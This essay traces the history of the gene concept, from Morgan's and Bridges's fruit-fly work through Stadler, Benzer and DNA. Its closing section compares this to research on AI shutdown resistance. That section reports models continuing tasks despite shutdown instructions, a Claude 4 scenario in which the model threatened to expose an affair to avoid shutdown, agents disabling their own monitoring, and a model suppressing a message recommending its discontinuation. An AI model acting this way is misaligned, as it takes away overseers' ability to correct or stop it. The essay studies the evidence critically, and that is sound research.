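Calvin Bridges, another of Morgan's students, answered this objection. Female fruit flies have two X chromosomes, while males have one X, from the mother, and a Y. White eyes are recessive, so a female needs two copies of the gene to have them. If a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, all the daughters should have red eyes and all the sons white. But a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red.

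In 1913 Bridges proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that some of her eggs contain both and others contain neither. An egg with both, fertilised by a sperm carrying a Y, grows into a white-eyed female. (In fruit flies, two X chromosomes make a female even with a Y present.) An egg with neither, fertilised by a sperm carrying an X, grows into a red-eyed male.

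He then looked at the cells under a microscope and reported in 1916 that the exceptional females always had two X chromosomes and a Y. Biologists had suspected that other parts of the egg or sperm might carry hereditary traits along with the chromosomes. Bridges answered that exceptional and ordinary flies came from the same parents, "the only difference being the parentage of a particular chromosome, the X". A fly showed the sex-linked traits of whichever parent its X came from. This is close to the logic of an intervention on a neural network, except that the change in the flies occurred naturally.

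Many geneticists and cell biologists of the time called this the most definitive proof of the chromosome theory. Novick and Scholl ask why, given that Sutton's version had already explained so much. They think biologists were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* (true cause). Under this standard, a scientist must first show that a cause exists and can produce the effect, using evidence other than how well it would explain the effect. Only then may the scientist use explanatory power to argue that the cause was responsible in a particular case. Successful prediction doesn't seem to be why biologists found the proof so convincing, since the historian Stephen Brush found that contemporaries were not especially swayed by the prediction.

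They find the same standard in the reception of Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every cell sheds tiny "gemmules" that collect in the reproductive organs. George Henry Lewes, who admired Darwin, granted that gemmules would explain the facts better than any earlier proposal. But he objected that nobody had shown that gemmules existed, or that they could multiply and travel as the theory required.

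Once biologists accepted the chromosome theory, they could no longer make whatever assumptions they liked about the gene. Vicedo quotes Morgan's later remark that, without a known mechanism, apparent exceptions to Mendel's laws might have led geneticists to make up "purely fictitious modifications" of those laws. A geneticist of 1909, for example, might well have explained the white-eyed daughters by proposing another factor. Once geneticists knew the mechanism, they had to look for an explanation in what the chromosomes did.

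### When the gene earned belief

Vicedo agrees with Novick and Scholl that explaining the Mendelian ratios was not enough to justify belief in genes, but they disagree about when that belief became justified.

For Vicedo, early genes were functional posits, which geneticists defined by what the genes did. Vicedo takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor the idea that scientists developing such a theory first describe a role and then look for the structure that fills it. In 1900 there was "a theory of the gene", which used genes to explain ratios, but no theory about genes themselves. A guide who sees condors circling and infers that a lion is feeding below may be mistaken, but already knows that lions exist. The geneticist had to infer both that genes caused the ratios and that genes existed at all. On this view, genes were only "calculating units" until the study of chromosomes supplied independent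 evidence.

Novick and Scholl give more credit to the crosses. They describe an example that Arend Hagedoorn published in 1911. A breed of rabbit has long white hair, and a breeder wants to know whether one cause in its gametes produces both features or two causes do. Crossing it with a short-haired coloured breed gives short-haired coloured young. When the breeder crosses these back to the long-haired white breed, half of the next generation are white and half are long-haired, but the two features sort independently, so they must have separate causes. Novick and Scholl think this is already evidence that the causes exist, because the breeder has varied one while holding the background steady.

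Much of the disagreement comes from the word "gene". 

The rabbit crosses are good evidence that the breeds differ in two ways that offspring inherit separately, but they are not evidence for particles, and Novick and Scholl do not say that they are. Morgan wrote in 1919 that crosses established that there were separate hereditary elements but nothing else about them, not even where they were.

### Real or fictitious

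By the time Morgan won the Nobel Prize in 1933, geneticists had mapped the genes of the fruit fly and matched the maps to visible features of the chromosomes. In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine* (1934), Morgan asked whether this entitled them to regard genes as material units. He answered that geneticists had no consensus on what genes were, or even on "whether they are real or purely fictitious", because the answer made no difference at the level of their experiments, where a cross gives the same ratio whether or not genes are material.

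This is surprising from someone who had spent twenty years locating genes, since fictitious things don't have locations. He most likely thought that where genes were was settled, but that what they were was still an open question. Novick and Scholl read the lecture in much the same way. His reason also holds only for some experiments. Whether a gene is a particle makes no difference to a breeder counting white-eyed flies, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how large a gene is or what radiation does to it.

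Hermann Muller, who had worked in Morgan's group, wrote in 1922 that the cell contains thousands of genes, "ultramicroscopic particles" in the chromosomes, and admitted that their chemistry was unknown. But he could say more about them than that they produced traits. A gene causes the cell to make copies of it, and if the gene changes, the copies include the change. Few substances could be expected to do that. Muller also estimated the number and size of genes, and later used X-rays to alter them.

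### Whether they were waiting

Only some of what Johannsen, East, Morgan and Muller wrote fits a reading of the first three as not-yet realists, waiting for better evidence, and of Muller as a realist.

Johannsen was certain in 1909 that genes existed, though Martens would not think so thin a description justified certainty. Johannsen became more sceptical as the evidence got better. In 1926, ten years after Bridges's paper, he added a section to his textbook in which he called it naive to project separate parts of the organism onto separate parts of the gamete. That looks like an objection to the whole approach, and it is hard to see what evidence would have removed it.

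East comes closer to not-yet realism. He wrote that biologists lacked "sufficient facts as yet" to give the notation a concrete meaning in terms of the structure of the germ cell, and added in a footnote that a factor represents some biological reality of unknown nature. But he also thought that a notation could serve its purpose without such a meaning, so he had little reason to look for one.

Morgan treated the chromosome theory much as Martens recommends. He stated his objections in 1910, took the theory more seriously once crossing over answered some of them, and by 1915, in *Localization of the Hereditary Material in the Germ Cells*, was calling the match between hereditary characters and chromosomes more than a coincidence. In his Nobel lecture, by contrast, he said that genes may be real or fictitious and that it doesn't matter which. He understood the question but had decided not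 to pursue it.

The "as if" attitude that Falk finds in most geneticists is closer to van Fraassen's acceptance without belief than to Martens's not-yet realism. A geneticist can treat genes as if they were real for an entire career, whatever the evidence, whereas a not-yet realist must explain what would settle whether they are real.

### Which attitude found more

Falk argues that progress came from the two attitudes together. Geneticists who treated genes as a device could use them where nobody could hope to find a particle. In 1918, for example, Ronald Fisher showed how to use the resemblance between relatives to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is genetic, without identifying any of the genes involved.

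For the other side, Falk's main example is the work of George Beadle and Edward Tatum on bread mould around 1941. Earlier researchers had started from a known hereditary trait and tried to work out its chemistry, with limited success. Beadle and Tatum worked in the opposite direction, using X-rays to damage genes and then looking for moulds that could no longer carry out a particular chemical reaction. They inferred what the normal gene did from the failure of the damaged one, and arrived at the idea that each gene controls one enzyme. Richard Goldschmidt held that the chromosome worked as a whole and denied that there were separate genes, so he had no normal gene to draw such an inference about. Falk thinks this kept him from the discovery.

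Neither example shows which attitude is better, because it is hard to tell whether a scientist believed an idea or only used it. Beadle and Tatum had to assume that there were separate genes for X-rays to damage, but they could have done so without being sure. Sturtevant's map, which Falk counts among the successes of the cautious approach, began from the literal idea that chromosomes exchange pieces. Lewes had distinguished use from belief decades earlier, when he called Darwin's gemmules a possible clue to great discoveries but refused to accept them as an explanation. A geneticist could likewise work on the assumption that genes were particles without believing it.

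Genetics would have advanced more slowly if every geneticist had agreed with Morgan's 1934 claim that the nature of the gene made no difference, because nobody would have had a reason to design an experiment whose result depended on what the gene was.

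## The gene under X-rays and in DNA: what the placeholder turned out to be

X-rays seemed to offer such an experiment. If radiation could change a gene, the number of changes at each dose might show how big a gene was. In 1927 Hermann Muller reported that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies, and many geneticists took this to mean that he had changed genes. Lewis Stadler, who produced mutations in barley with X-rays at about the same time, came to doubt that interpretation. He explained why in "The Gene", a lecture from December 1953 that *Science* published after his death the next year. In *Bacteriophage T4 and Our Present Concept of the Gene*, Doermann (1971) still counted the lecture as a landmark in the history of genetics.

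### Counting mutations

Natural mutations are rare, so to count many at once, Muller looked for lethal mutations anywhere on the X chromosome. He bred irradiated males so that each of their X chromosomes ended up in a separate family of flies. Half the sons in every family died regardless, and the other half carried the irradiated chromosome. If that chromosome had acquired a lethal mutation, the family had no sons, which he could see at a glance. X-rays raised the frequency of lethal mutations more than a hundredfold. They also produced visible mutations, some of which breeders already knew from unirradiated flies.

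The number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose of X-rays. According to *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene*, geneticists took this as evidence that the gene mutates as a single unit. Radiation arrives in discrete packets, so they inferred that the genetic material was also made of discrete, indivisible units, the genes. The inference is weak, because discrete hits can damage continuous material just as easily.

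The physicist Max Delbrück went further in 1935. He treated the gene as a molecule whose atoms have several stable arrangements, and a mutation as a jump from one arrangement to another. Suppose that a dose of X-rays produces $n$ ionisations per unit volume (an ionisation knocks an electron out of an atom), and that one ionisation anywhere in a volume $V$ is enough to cause the mutation. The chance of a mutation is then

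$$p = 1 - e^{-nV} \approx nV$$

as long as $p$ is small. This gives the straight line that experimenters found. If a mutation needed two hits, the frequency would rise with the square of the dose. Dividing $p$ by $n$ gives the volume, and Delbrück arrived at a gene of about 1,000 atoms.

He got a second number from temperature. Heat alone occasionally gives a molecule enough energy to rearrange itself, at a rate proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where $E$ is the energy needed, $T$ the absolute temperature and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. From the frequency of natural mutations at different temperatures, Delbrück estimated $E$ at about 1.5 electronvolts. An ionisation spends about 30, which is enough to change any gene, however stable. X-rays should therefore make a smaller proportional difference to unstable genes, which already mutate often, and experiments confirmed this too. Erwin Schrödinger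 made the model famous in his book *What Is Life?*

Stadler concluded that the model had no valid relationship to the experiments behind it. The calculation depended on $p$, which counted everything that breeders had classed as a mutation. When geneticists examined X-ray mutants individually, they found that many had lost or rearranged pieces of chromosome, with no sign of a change inside a gene. Nobody knew what share of the total these made up, or whether that share varied between treatments. If single ionisations removed short pieces of chromosome, the result would also be a straight line, so the line was not evidence that genes had changed. Delbrück's estimate of 1,000 atoms might therefore not describe a gene.

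Geneticists could find the mistake only because chromosomes are big enough to examine. Stadler imagined that if the hereditary material had been too small for anyone to study individual cases, geneticists would have gone on refining the model, adjusting its numbers when a prediction failed and adding variables or even new hypothetical units. Morgan had complained about much the same habit in 1909, but Delbrück's model is a more worrying case because it was precise and had made correct predictions.

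Muller and others argued that at least some of the mutations were real changes in genes. At several places on the fly's chromosomes, X-rays had produced a mutant and more X-rays had restored the normal form, which couldn't happen if the gene were gone. But an intact gene can also stop working, for instance when a rearrangement moves it next to different material. In maize, Barbara McClintock had found unstable mutants in which something seemed to switch a gene off reversibly. Geneticists therefore had no good test for a real change in a gene, since a mutant that never reverted might be missing the gene, and one that did revert might only have had a silent gene.

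### Two things called a gene

Stadler traced the trouble to the way geneticists reported their results. The statement "X-rays induce gene mutations" combines an observation with an explanation. The observation is that the offspring of irradiated organisms inherited a new trait as though a gene had changed, and the explanation is that a gene did change. The observation is a permanent addition to knowledge, but later evidence may overturn the explanation. Stadler's rule was to state the two separately, because otherwise people confuse "what we know with what we only think we know". The report that a language model "tried to avoid shutdown" also combines an observed action with an explanation of it.

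He then drew the same distinction for the gene itself. The operational gene is the smallest segment of the hereditary thread that experimenters can consistently link to a particular genetic effect. They cannot assume that it is a single molecule, that it is indivisible, or that it has sharp boundaries, because they have no experiment that would show any of these. The hypothetical gene is the unit that each geneticist imagines to explain the results, with whatever further properties seem plausible.

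Stadler's own work on maize shows why this mattered. Geneticists knew many versions of a gene called $R$, which affects the colour of the plant and its seeds, and assumed that each version was a different form of one unit. He found that some versions contained at least two adjacent elements, one for plant colour and one for seed colour. Paired chromosomes occasionally misaligned and exchanged segments, leaving one with a single element and the other with three. The plants that had lost an element looked and bred just like plants with an ordinary mutation in $R$. Even their pollen, which is very sensitive to missing genes, grew normally.

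Morgan had argued in 1919 that such a series of versions could not come from a cluster of neighbouring genes. He reasoned that if two mutants had damage to different genes in the cluster, each would supply what the other lacked and their offspring would be normal, but the offspring of such crosses were not. His argument assumed that each mutation changes only one gene. If a mutation can remove several neighbouring genes at once, two mutants may lack some of the same genes, and then their offspring will not be normal.

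Stadler also used the distinction to settle a public disagreement. Richard Goldschmidt had declared that genes do not exist. Alfred Sturtevant had replied that particular regions of the chromosome are necessary for particular reactions and behave as units in crossing over, and that this proved that genes exist. On Stadler's reading, Goldschmidt was right about the hypothetical gene, or at least about the version he had in mind, and Sturtevant was right about the operational one. Sturtevant's point was modest, since almost any difference along the chromosome would satisfy the operational definition. Still, the operational gene is more than an intervening variable, because a segment of a chromosome is a physical thing with a location.

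Of all the geneticists up to this point, Stadler comes closest to Martens's not-yet realism. He did not dismiss the hypothetical gene as meaningless. He quoted a joke by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald about two people arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise, a quarrel no experiment could settle. By contrast, the questions he most hoped new experiments would answer were about what genes were, and he said geneticists first needed a way to identify a change inside a gene. But his caution did not lead him to the answer. He wrote that physical science had no model of how genes duplicate, although James Watson and Francis Crick had published one in April 1953.

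### Benzer's three units

In 1954 Seymour Benzer began to study the internal structure of two genes in T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. T4 mutants known as rII grow on one strain of the bacterium but not on another, called K. If two different rII mutants infect the same cell and exchange segments of DNA, they occasionally produce a normal virus, which can multiply on K. Benzer could therefore detect very rare exchanges and so distinguish mutations that lay extremely close together.

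He used a second test, the cis-trans test, to find out whether two mutations damaged the same function. He infected K with both mutants at once. If their defects were in different functional units, each virus supplied what the other lacked, and both multiplied. If the defects were in the same unit, neither virus had a working copy, and almost nothing grew. For comparison, he could infect the cell with a normal virus and one carrying both defects, and these should always grow. The rII mutants fell into two groups, A and B, and all the group A mutations lay on one side of a point on the map and all the group B mutations on the other.

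Benzer gave each kind of unit its own name. A cistron is a stretch that acts as one unit in the cis-trans test. A recon is the smallest piece that viruses can exchange, and a muton is the smallest piece whose alteration can produce a mutant. As Doermann reports, Benzer mapped more than 2,400 mutants to 308 different sites within the two cistrons. The mutations were very unevenly spread, and a single site accounted for 517 of about 1,600 that had arisen spontaneously. Many other sites turned up only once or twice, so he must have missed some. If these rare sites are all equally likely to mutate, the number of mutants per site follows a Poisson distribution, and the expected number of unseen sites is

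$$n_0 = \frac{n_1^2}{2n_2}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of sites seen once and $n_2$ the number seen twice. Benzer estimated 120 unseen sites, for a total of at least 428. The unit of function contained hundreds of places where the virus could mutate or recombine, and he put the size of a recon at no more than two base pairs of DNA.

Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, argues that textbooks oversimplify when, as they often do, they describe this as the end of a gene that was supposed to be the unit of function, recombination and mutation all at once. Most classical geneticists did not think that a mutation changed the whole gene, and Muller repeatedly denied it. Many did believe that chromosomes could not exchange segments in the middle of a gene, but they had also identified genes through crosses, and the two methods could pick out different segments. In 1913 Sturtevant saw no exchange between the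 mutations for white and eosin (pale pinkish) eyes in fruit flies, and concluded that they were versions of one gene. With enough flies, he would probably have seen some. Later geneticists who spoke of "the gene" for white and eosin could have meant either a segment that never splits or the segment that Sturtevant had identified, and these turned out to be different.

The cis-trans test does not single out one correct unit either, because its result depends on what counts as normal growth. Two mutations may each leave a slightly faulty protein that still works well enough for the virus to grow. The test will then assign them to different cistrons, even if both lie in the stretch of DNA that codes for that one protein. Benzer avoided this problem by using mutants with no remaining activity. Kitcher points out that a biologist could also avoid it by counting a virus as normal only if its proteins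 are normal, but this abandons the visible traits that classical geneticists had used.

### DNA

Muller had noticed in 1922 that a gene is copied along with any changes in it, and the double helix explained how. DNA consists of two strands of bases, with A always opposite T and G opposite C. When the strands separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner, so a changed base is copied as faithfully as an unchanged one.

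Crick and his colleagues then used Benzer's B cistron to work out how cells read DNA. They had mutants that seemed to have one base too many or too few. If the cell reads bases in groups of a fixed size from a fixed starting point, an extra base should garble everything after it, and removing a base nearby should restore most of the message, which it usually did. Viruses with two changes of the same sign, such as two extra bases, were still defective. But viruses with three such changes worked, which suggested that the cell reads bases in threes. George Streisinger and his colleagues later confirmed the idea in a protein they could isolate. A run of the protein's building blocks had changed between an added base and a deleted one, as Crick's group had predicted.

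By the 1960s biologists could say what a gene was made of, how it copied itself and how it specified a protein. This was a thick description, and for a while only one kind of thing seemed to fit it, a continuous stretch of DNA that codes for one protein chain. Biologists then found exceptions. François Jacob and Jacques Monod found one in bacteria, which control their lactose-digesting genes through a nearby stretch of DNA called the operator. When a certain protein binds to the operator, the genes stay off. The operator codes for no product, but a mutation in it can change what the bacterium does. Whether it counts as a gene therefore depends on whether a gene has to code for something or only has to make a heritable difference.

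In the 1970s biologists discovered that the coding regions of plant and animal genes are often interrupted by long stretches that the cell removes before making the protein. The cell can also join the remaining pieces in different combinations, so one stretch of DNA may produce several proteins, and some products combine pieces from different chromosomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, found that overlapping and scattered genes are the norm. Researchers associated with the project proposed in 2007 that a gene is a union of DNA sequences that encode "a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". Under this definition, a biologist identifies a gene by starting from its products and working back to the DNA.

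### What "gene" had referred to

Kenneth Waters makes the best case that all this vindicated the early gene. Classical geneticists explained why some flies have white eyes and others red, not why flies have eyes at all. Their principle was that a difference in a gene causes a difference in a trait. Molecular biologists could later find the difference in the gene in the DNA, case by case. They also relied on the older work to do this. Weber points out in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds* that they used the classical criteria to isolate many fruit fly genes before describing them chemically.

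Others think that molecular biologists replaced the old concept with a different one. Michael Ruse argued that the Mendelian and molecular genes are incompatible, partly because geneticists had treated the Mendelian gene as a single unit of function, recombination and mutation. Kitcher's history weakens that reason, but David Hull had a separate objection to matching the two concepts neatly. Many different molecular arrangements can make one trait dominant over another, and the same molecular mechanism can produce different Mendelian patterns, so biologists could not substitute any single molecular property for "dominant".

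The popular comparison between genes and water is "not quite right", according to The Philosophers' Magazine. People talked about H₂O long before anyone knew its composition, and the comparison suggests that Mendel and Johannsen may likewise have been talking about stretches of DNA without knowing it. Weber shows the problem by asking whether the word "gene" in 1940 already referred to the genes of bacteria, which nobody had yet found. Morgan's group had identified genes as things that lie in a line on chromosomes, follow Mendel's laws, cross over and mutate. At first, mutation was the only one of these properties seen in bacteria. Bacteria therefore had no genes in the 1940 sense if Mendelian behaviour was part of what fixed the word's reference, but if it wasn't, little in the geneticists' usage excluded other contributors to heredity, including material outside the nucleus.

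Coding for a protein also doesn't explain all the properties on the list in the way that the structure of H₂O explains the behaviour of water. Mendel's ratios come from the way chromosomes pair and separate, so a stretch of DNA that codes for nothing also follows those ratios. Whether a sequence is a gene also depends on its surroundings, since it makes a protein only in a cell with the right machinery. Weber concludes that the reference of "gene" shifted as biologists changed their methods and the organisms they studied, but he thinks this is compatible with realism about biology because the different uses picked out different real things.

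Kitcher reaches a similar view with a different argument. Geneticists were always referring to pieces of chromosome, even those who rejected the chromosome theory, but they divided the chromosome in different ways on different occasions. Kitcher thinks Goldschmidt was wrong to deny that any division was correct, as were his opponents to insist on just one. He writes that "there is no molecular biology of the gene", only of the genetic material. Biologists who map traits, test functions or study proteins can each use the division that suits their work.

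Lenny Moss warns against confusing two concepts of the gene that biologists still use. In the first sense, a gene for blue eyes is whatever lets a breeder or doctor predict blue eyes. It need not contain instructions for making anything blue, and often it is a broken version of a DNA sequence that can be broken in many ways. In the second sense, a gene is a piece of DNA with a definite sequence that the organism uses as a resource, perhaps in many tissues and at many stages of development. It is not for any one trait. People who confuse the two come to believe that the DNA contains a plan for blue eyes. They have good evidence that a gene predicts blue eyes and good evidence that a gene is a definite piece of DNA, but the evidence concerns genes in two different senses.

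The early gene is best described as "broken up", although one part of it survived intact. Morgan's group was right that hereditary differences had places on chromosomes, but the assumption that each place held one natural unit did not survive. This mostly supports Martens. Someone who believed in genes in 1909 could not have said whether they believed in a coding sequence, an operator or a cluster, and the later discovery of DNA did not make their belief any more definite in retrospect. But it also suggests that suspending judgement about "the gene" as a whole would have been too sweeping, because by 1916 geneticists had good reason to take claims about location literally, decades before they had good reason to say what was located there.

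### What Benzer was prepared to believe

Benzer's notebooks can help show whether a realist attitude changes what a scientist investigates. Ishida (2014), in *Models in Scientific Practice*, uses them to trace what Benzer did with his genetic maps. Benzer read the maps as pictures of DNA, with each mutation as a point on a line. In February 1955, he found four mutants that did not fit this picture. Mutant 47 never produced a normal virus when crossed with 168, 295 or 312, so all four should have been at the same point. But 168 did produce normal viruses when crossed with 295 and with 312, so it could not be at the same point as them.

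Benzer redrew the four mutants as overlapping bars. Mutant 47 became a long bar at the bottom, with 168 and 295 above different parts of it. Ishida takes the redrawing as evidence of realism. The first map recorded the results well enough, but in a physical molecule, two points that are apart can't both be at zero distance from a third. Benzer wanted a map he could read as a picture of DNA. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone who only wanted a usable chart might also object to impossible distances.

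For the next few years, he used the bars mainly as a filing system. Comparing 2,400 mutants in pairs would have taken almost 2.9 million crosses. Instead, he crossed each new mutant with seven that had very long bars, which showed roughly where it belonged, and then with a few that had shorter bars to narrow the position down. After that, he needed to compare it only with the mutants in the same small segment. For this purpose, an overlap meant only that two mutants had failed to produce a normal virus, so the method would have worked equally well if the bars had corresponded to nothing in the DNA.

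He had suspected from the start that the bars might represent missing stretches of DNA, and in 1961 he and Masayasu Nomura tested this. If a stretch was missing, two mutations on either side of it should be closer together, and so recombine less often, than in a virus with the stretch in place, whereas the distance should stay the same if the stretch was only altered. They found that the distance was shorter, which indicated that the DNA was missing.

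Ishida argues that Benzer needed both ways of using the map, and that neither a thoroughgoing realist nor a thoroughgoing instrumentalist (someone who treats theories only as useful tools) can explain why it was reasonable to combine them. A not-yet realist can explain it fairly easily. A researcher can use the bars to sort mutants, or design an experiment to find out whether the bars represent missing DNA, without already believing that they do, as long as someone regards the question as having an answer. Before the 1961 experiment, Benzer often called these mutants "deletions", in quotation marks.

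## Shutdown tests: a goal inferred from behaviour alone

Mendel inferred his hidden elements from counts of peas, without knowing what the elements were. Researchers do something similar when they count how often a language model avoids shutdown and ask whether it has the goal of staying on. The best-known counts come from experiments that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, began publishing in 2025.

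### Palisade's maths test

Palisade gave models a series of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far and gives results for thirteen leading models. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

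Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The results were more surprising after Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that models should comply even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only after Palisade wrote that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

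A model may prevent its own shutdown without wanting to survive. Palisade's researchers have said that much of this behaviour comes from something like a drive to finish the task, and that they never claimed the models wanted to survive. Stadler's rule of stating an observation separately from its explanation is useful here, because even the phrase "shutdown resistance" suggests a motive.

### Shutdown without an unfinished task

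A model that resists shutdown in Palisade's test both stays on and gets to finish its work, so we can't tell from the test which of the two explains the resistance. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to separate the two explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They ran a similar maths test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

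| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because the Google DeepMind team used a stricter standard. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around before complying.

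Moving the shutdown to the end of the task let the team test whether Gemini resisted to survive or to finish its work, much as Hagedoorn's crosses had separated white fur from long fur in rabbits. If Gemini had been protecting itself, it should have resisted even after finishing the maths, and most of all when the team said they would wipe and replace it. It didn't resist after the maths, and the threat of replacement didn't produce the most resistance. The team then gave the clearer instructions to o3 and o4-mini, and neither model resisted in 500 runs per condition.

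These zeros don't rule out rare resistance. If a model resists with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 1,000 runs without resistance are good evidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The clearest instructions also changed two things at once, giving shutdown priority and telling the model to keep requesting problems. The second instruction was added because the model had sometimes stopped, apparently taking this to be the way to comply.

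When Gemini disobeyed the instruction to comply, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the investigators compared Gemini's situation to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real challenge is to take it anyway. A reader of the report was less convinced, saying that you would not hide your pen if someone told you to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who asked take the pen.

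Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but these had not eliminated the resistance. The Google DeepMind team ran Palisade's wording in their version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than their own wording. They concluded that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, though the large effect of clear instructions counts against a strong one. Their results don't explain the behaviour of Grok 4, the model that had resisted most often under Palisade's clearer instructions, because they did not test it.

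### Four explanations

At least four explanations of shutdown resistance remain, and *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list. The model may have a drive to survive, or a drive to finish whatever task it has. It may be playing a role learned from text, such as the rebellious computer of science fiction or a player who has to beat the game. Or it may have misread its instructions.

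The three questions from the dark matter debate help to distinguish these four explanations. The first is what researchers know about each explanation apart from the resistance itself. Three of the four have some independent support. Developers train models to complete tasks by rewarding success, models readily take on roles, and Gemini's reasoning showed confusion about what the user wanted. This is the kind of evidence the *vera causa* standard requires, but it doesn't identify a state inside the network.

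The best-known support for a drive to survive comes from a different experiment. As Thorstad describes it, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Critics have pointed out that the experimenters had closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that a model can act this way, but it is weak evidence of a lasting drive.

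The explanations also differ in kind. A misread instruction is closer to a false belief than to a goal, and clearer wording should correct it. A drive to survive would persist from one task to the next, unlike a role, which lasts only as long as the scene that prompts it. Saying only that "something in the model" makes it resist shutdown leaves open whether the model has a goal of its own, so a not-yet realist would suspend judgement here, as with dark matter.

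A commenter on Google DeepMind's report objected that survival and task completion are not really rivals, because an agent can usually achieve more of any goal by staying on, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On this view, the models recognised a reason to avoid shutdown but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing the reasoning "shutdown would stop me doing this task" from a general tendency towards self-preservation, left over from training, that appears in every setting. Explaining the results requires only the task-specific reasoning.

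The commenter answered that this was dangerous enough, because a model could work out again in every session that it should stay on. The investigator was more hopeful, because if a model's goals come from its instructions, developers can add an instruction that people may always turn it off.

The commenter may well be right about the danger, but a conclusion that a model reaches anew each time differs from a standing goal, and researchers would look for it in a different place. The suggestion that instructions merely outweighed the reason to stay on is also weak because it fits any rate of compliance unless someone says in advance how strong that reason is. Morgan complained about similar extra factors in 1909.

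### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, is repeating mistakes from attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, but when he recorded and counted Nim's exchanges with his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's best-known long "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, with almost no grammar.

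Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in work on scheming, along with missing control conditions and no agreement on what would count as evidence. In their shutdown example, researchers tell a model both to answer as many questions as it can and to shut itself down, and it sometimes does one and sometimes the other. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also informed that another is better, might switch between the two in the same way, and nobody would think that made it a threat to humanity.

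The dessert example is a good reason not to infer a survival drive from wavering alone. It fits Palisade's first condition better than the later conditions, where Grok 4 kept resisting shutdown in most runs even after Palisade told it which instruction to follow.

Critics also object to saying that models "want" or "understand" things. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires, and the performance does not predict what the actor will do offstage. But the comparison can also support the language they criticise. Most users meet the same character each time, the helpful assistant, and what that character is disposed to do matters a great deal. A researcher could then attribute a goal to the character without claiming that the network has one. Some mental vocabulary is also hard to avoid, because strategic deception means trying to make someone believe something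 the deceiver does not believe.

Others have warned of the opposite mistake, which is to overlook real cognition. Asterisk's *Are we smart enough to know how smart AIs are* recalls that behaviourists declined to explain animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly for fear of treating animals as human. Biologists later found complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, calls it the "mimicry trap" when people admit that an animal or machine performs well but dismiss the performance as mere imitation. Terrace's method guards against both errors, since a careful count with a proper comparison could also have favoured the apes.

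Some critics also argue that, when the possible harm is catastrophic, people should act before the evidence is complete. Gupta and colleagues agree that behaviour alone can justify closer monitoring and incident reporting, but they think researchers should still describe uncertain evidence as uncertain. Society can therefore take precautions without deciding whether the model has a goal.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

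Companies face the same problem outside such tests. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for two cases of misconduct by its agents (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Propensity Inference* why another count of shutdown resistance would not help much. A newly trained model that interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessor may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process people have set up. Either change would produce the same result in a shutdown test, but the two could lead to different behaviour under a threat that did not resemble shutdown. A better test would compare cases where interference could save the model with cases where it would not affect the model's survival.

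Their own study, from the UK AI Security Institute, used 23 models and 11 scenarios. In one scenario, a model that selects important messages for a chief executive can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing it. They varied twelve features independently, including threats to the model, conflict between its goals and those of the people involved, and whether the misconduct would work. From 628,653 runs, they fitted the formula

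$$P(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_{i=1}^{12} c_i(F_i)\right)}$$

Here $F_i$ is the setting of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its fitted effect, and $b$ is the baseline for the model and scenario. The effects add on the log-odds scale, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%.

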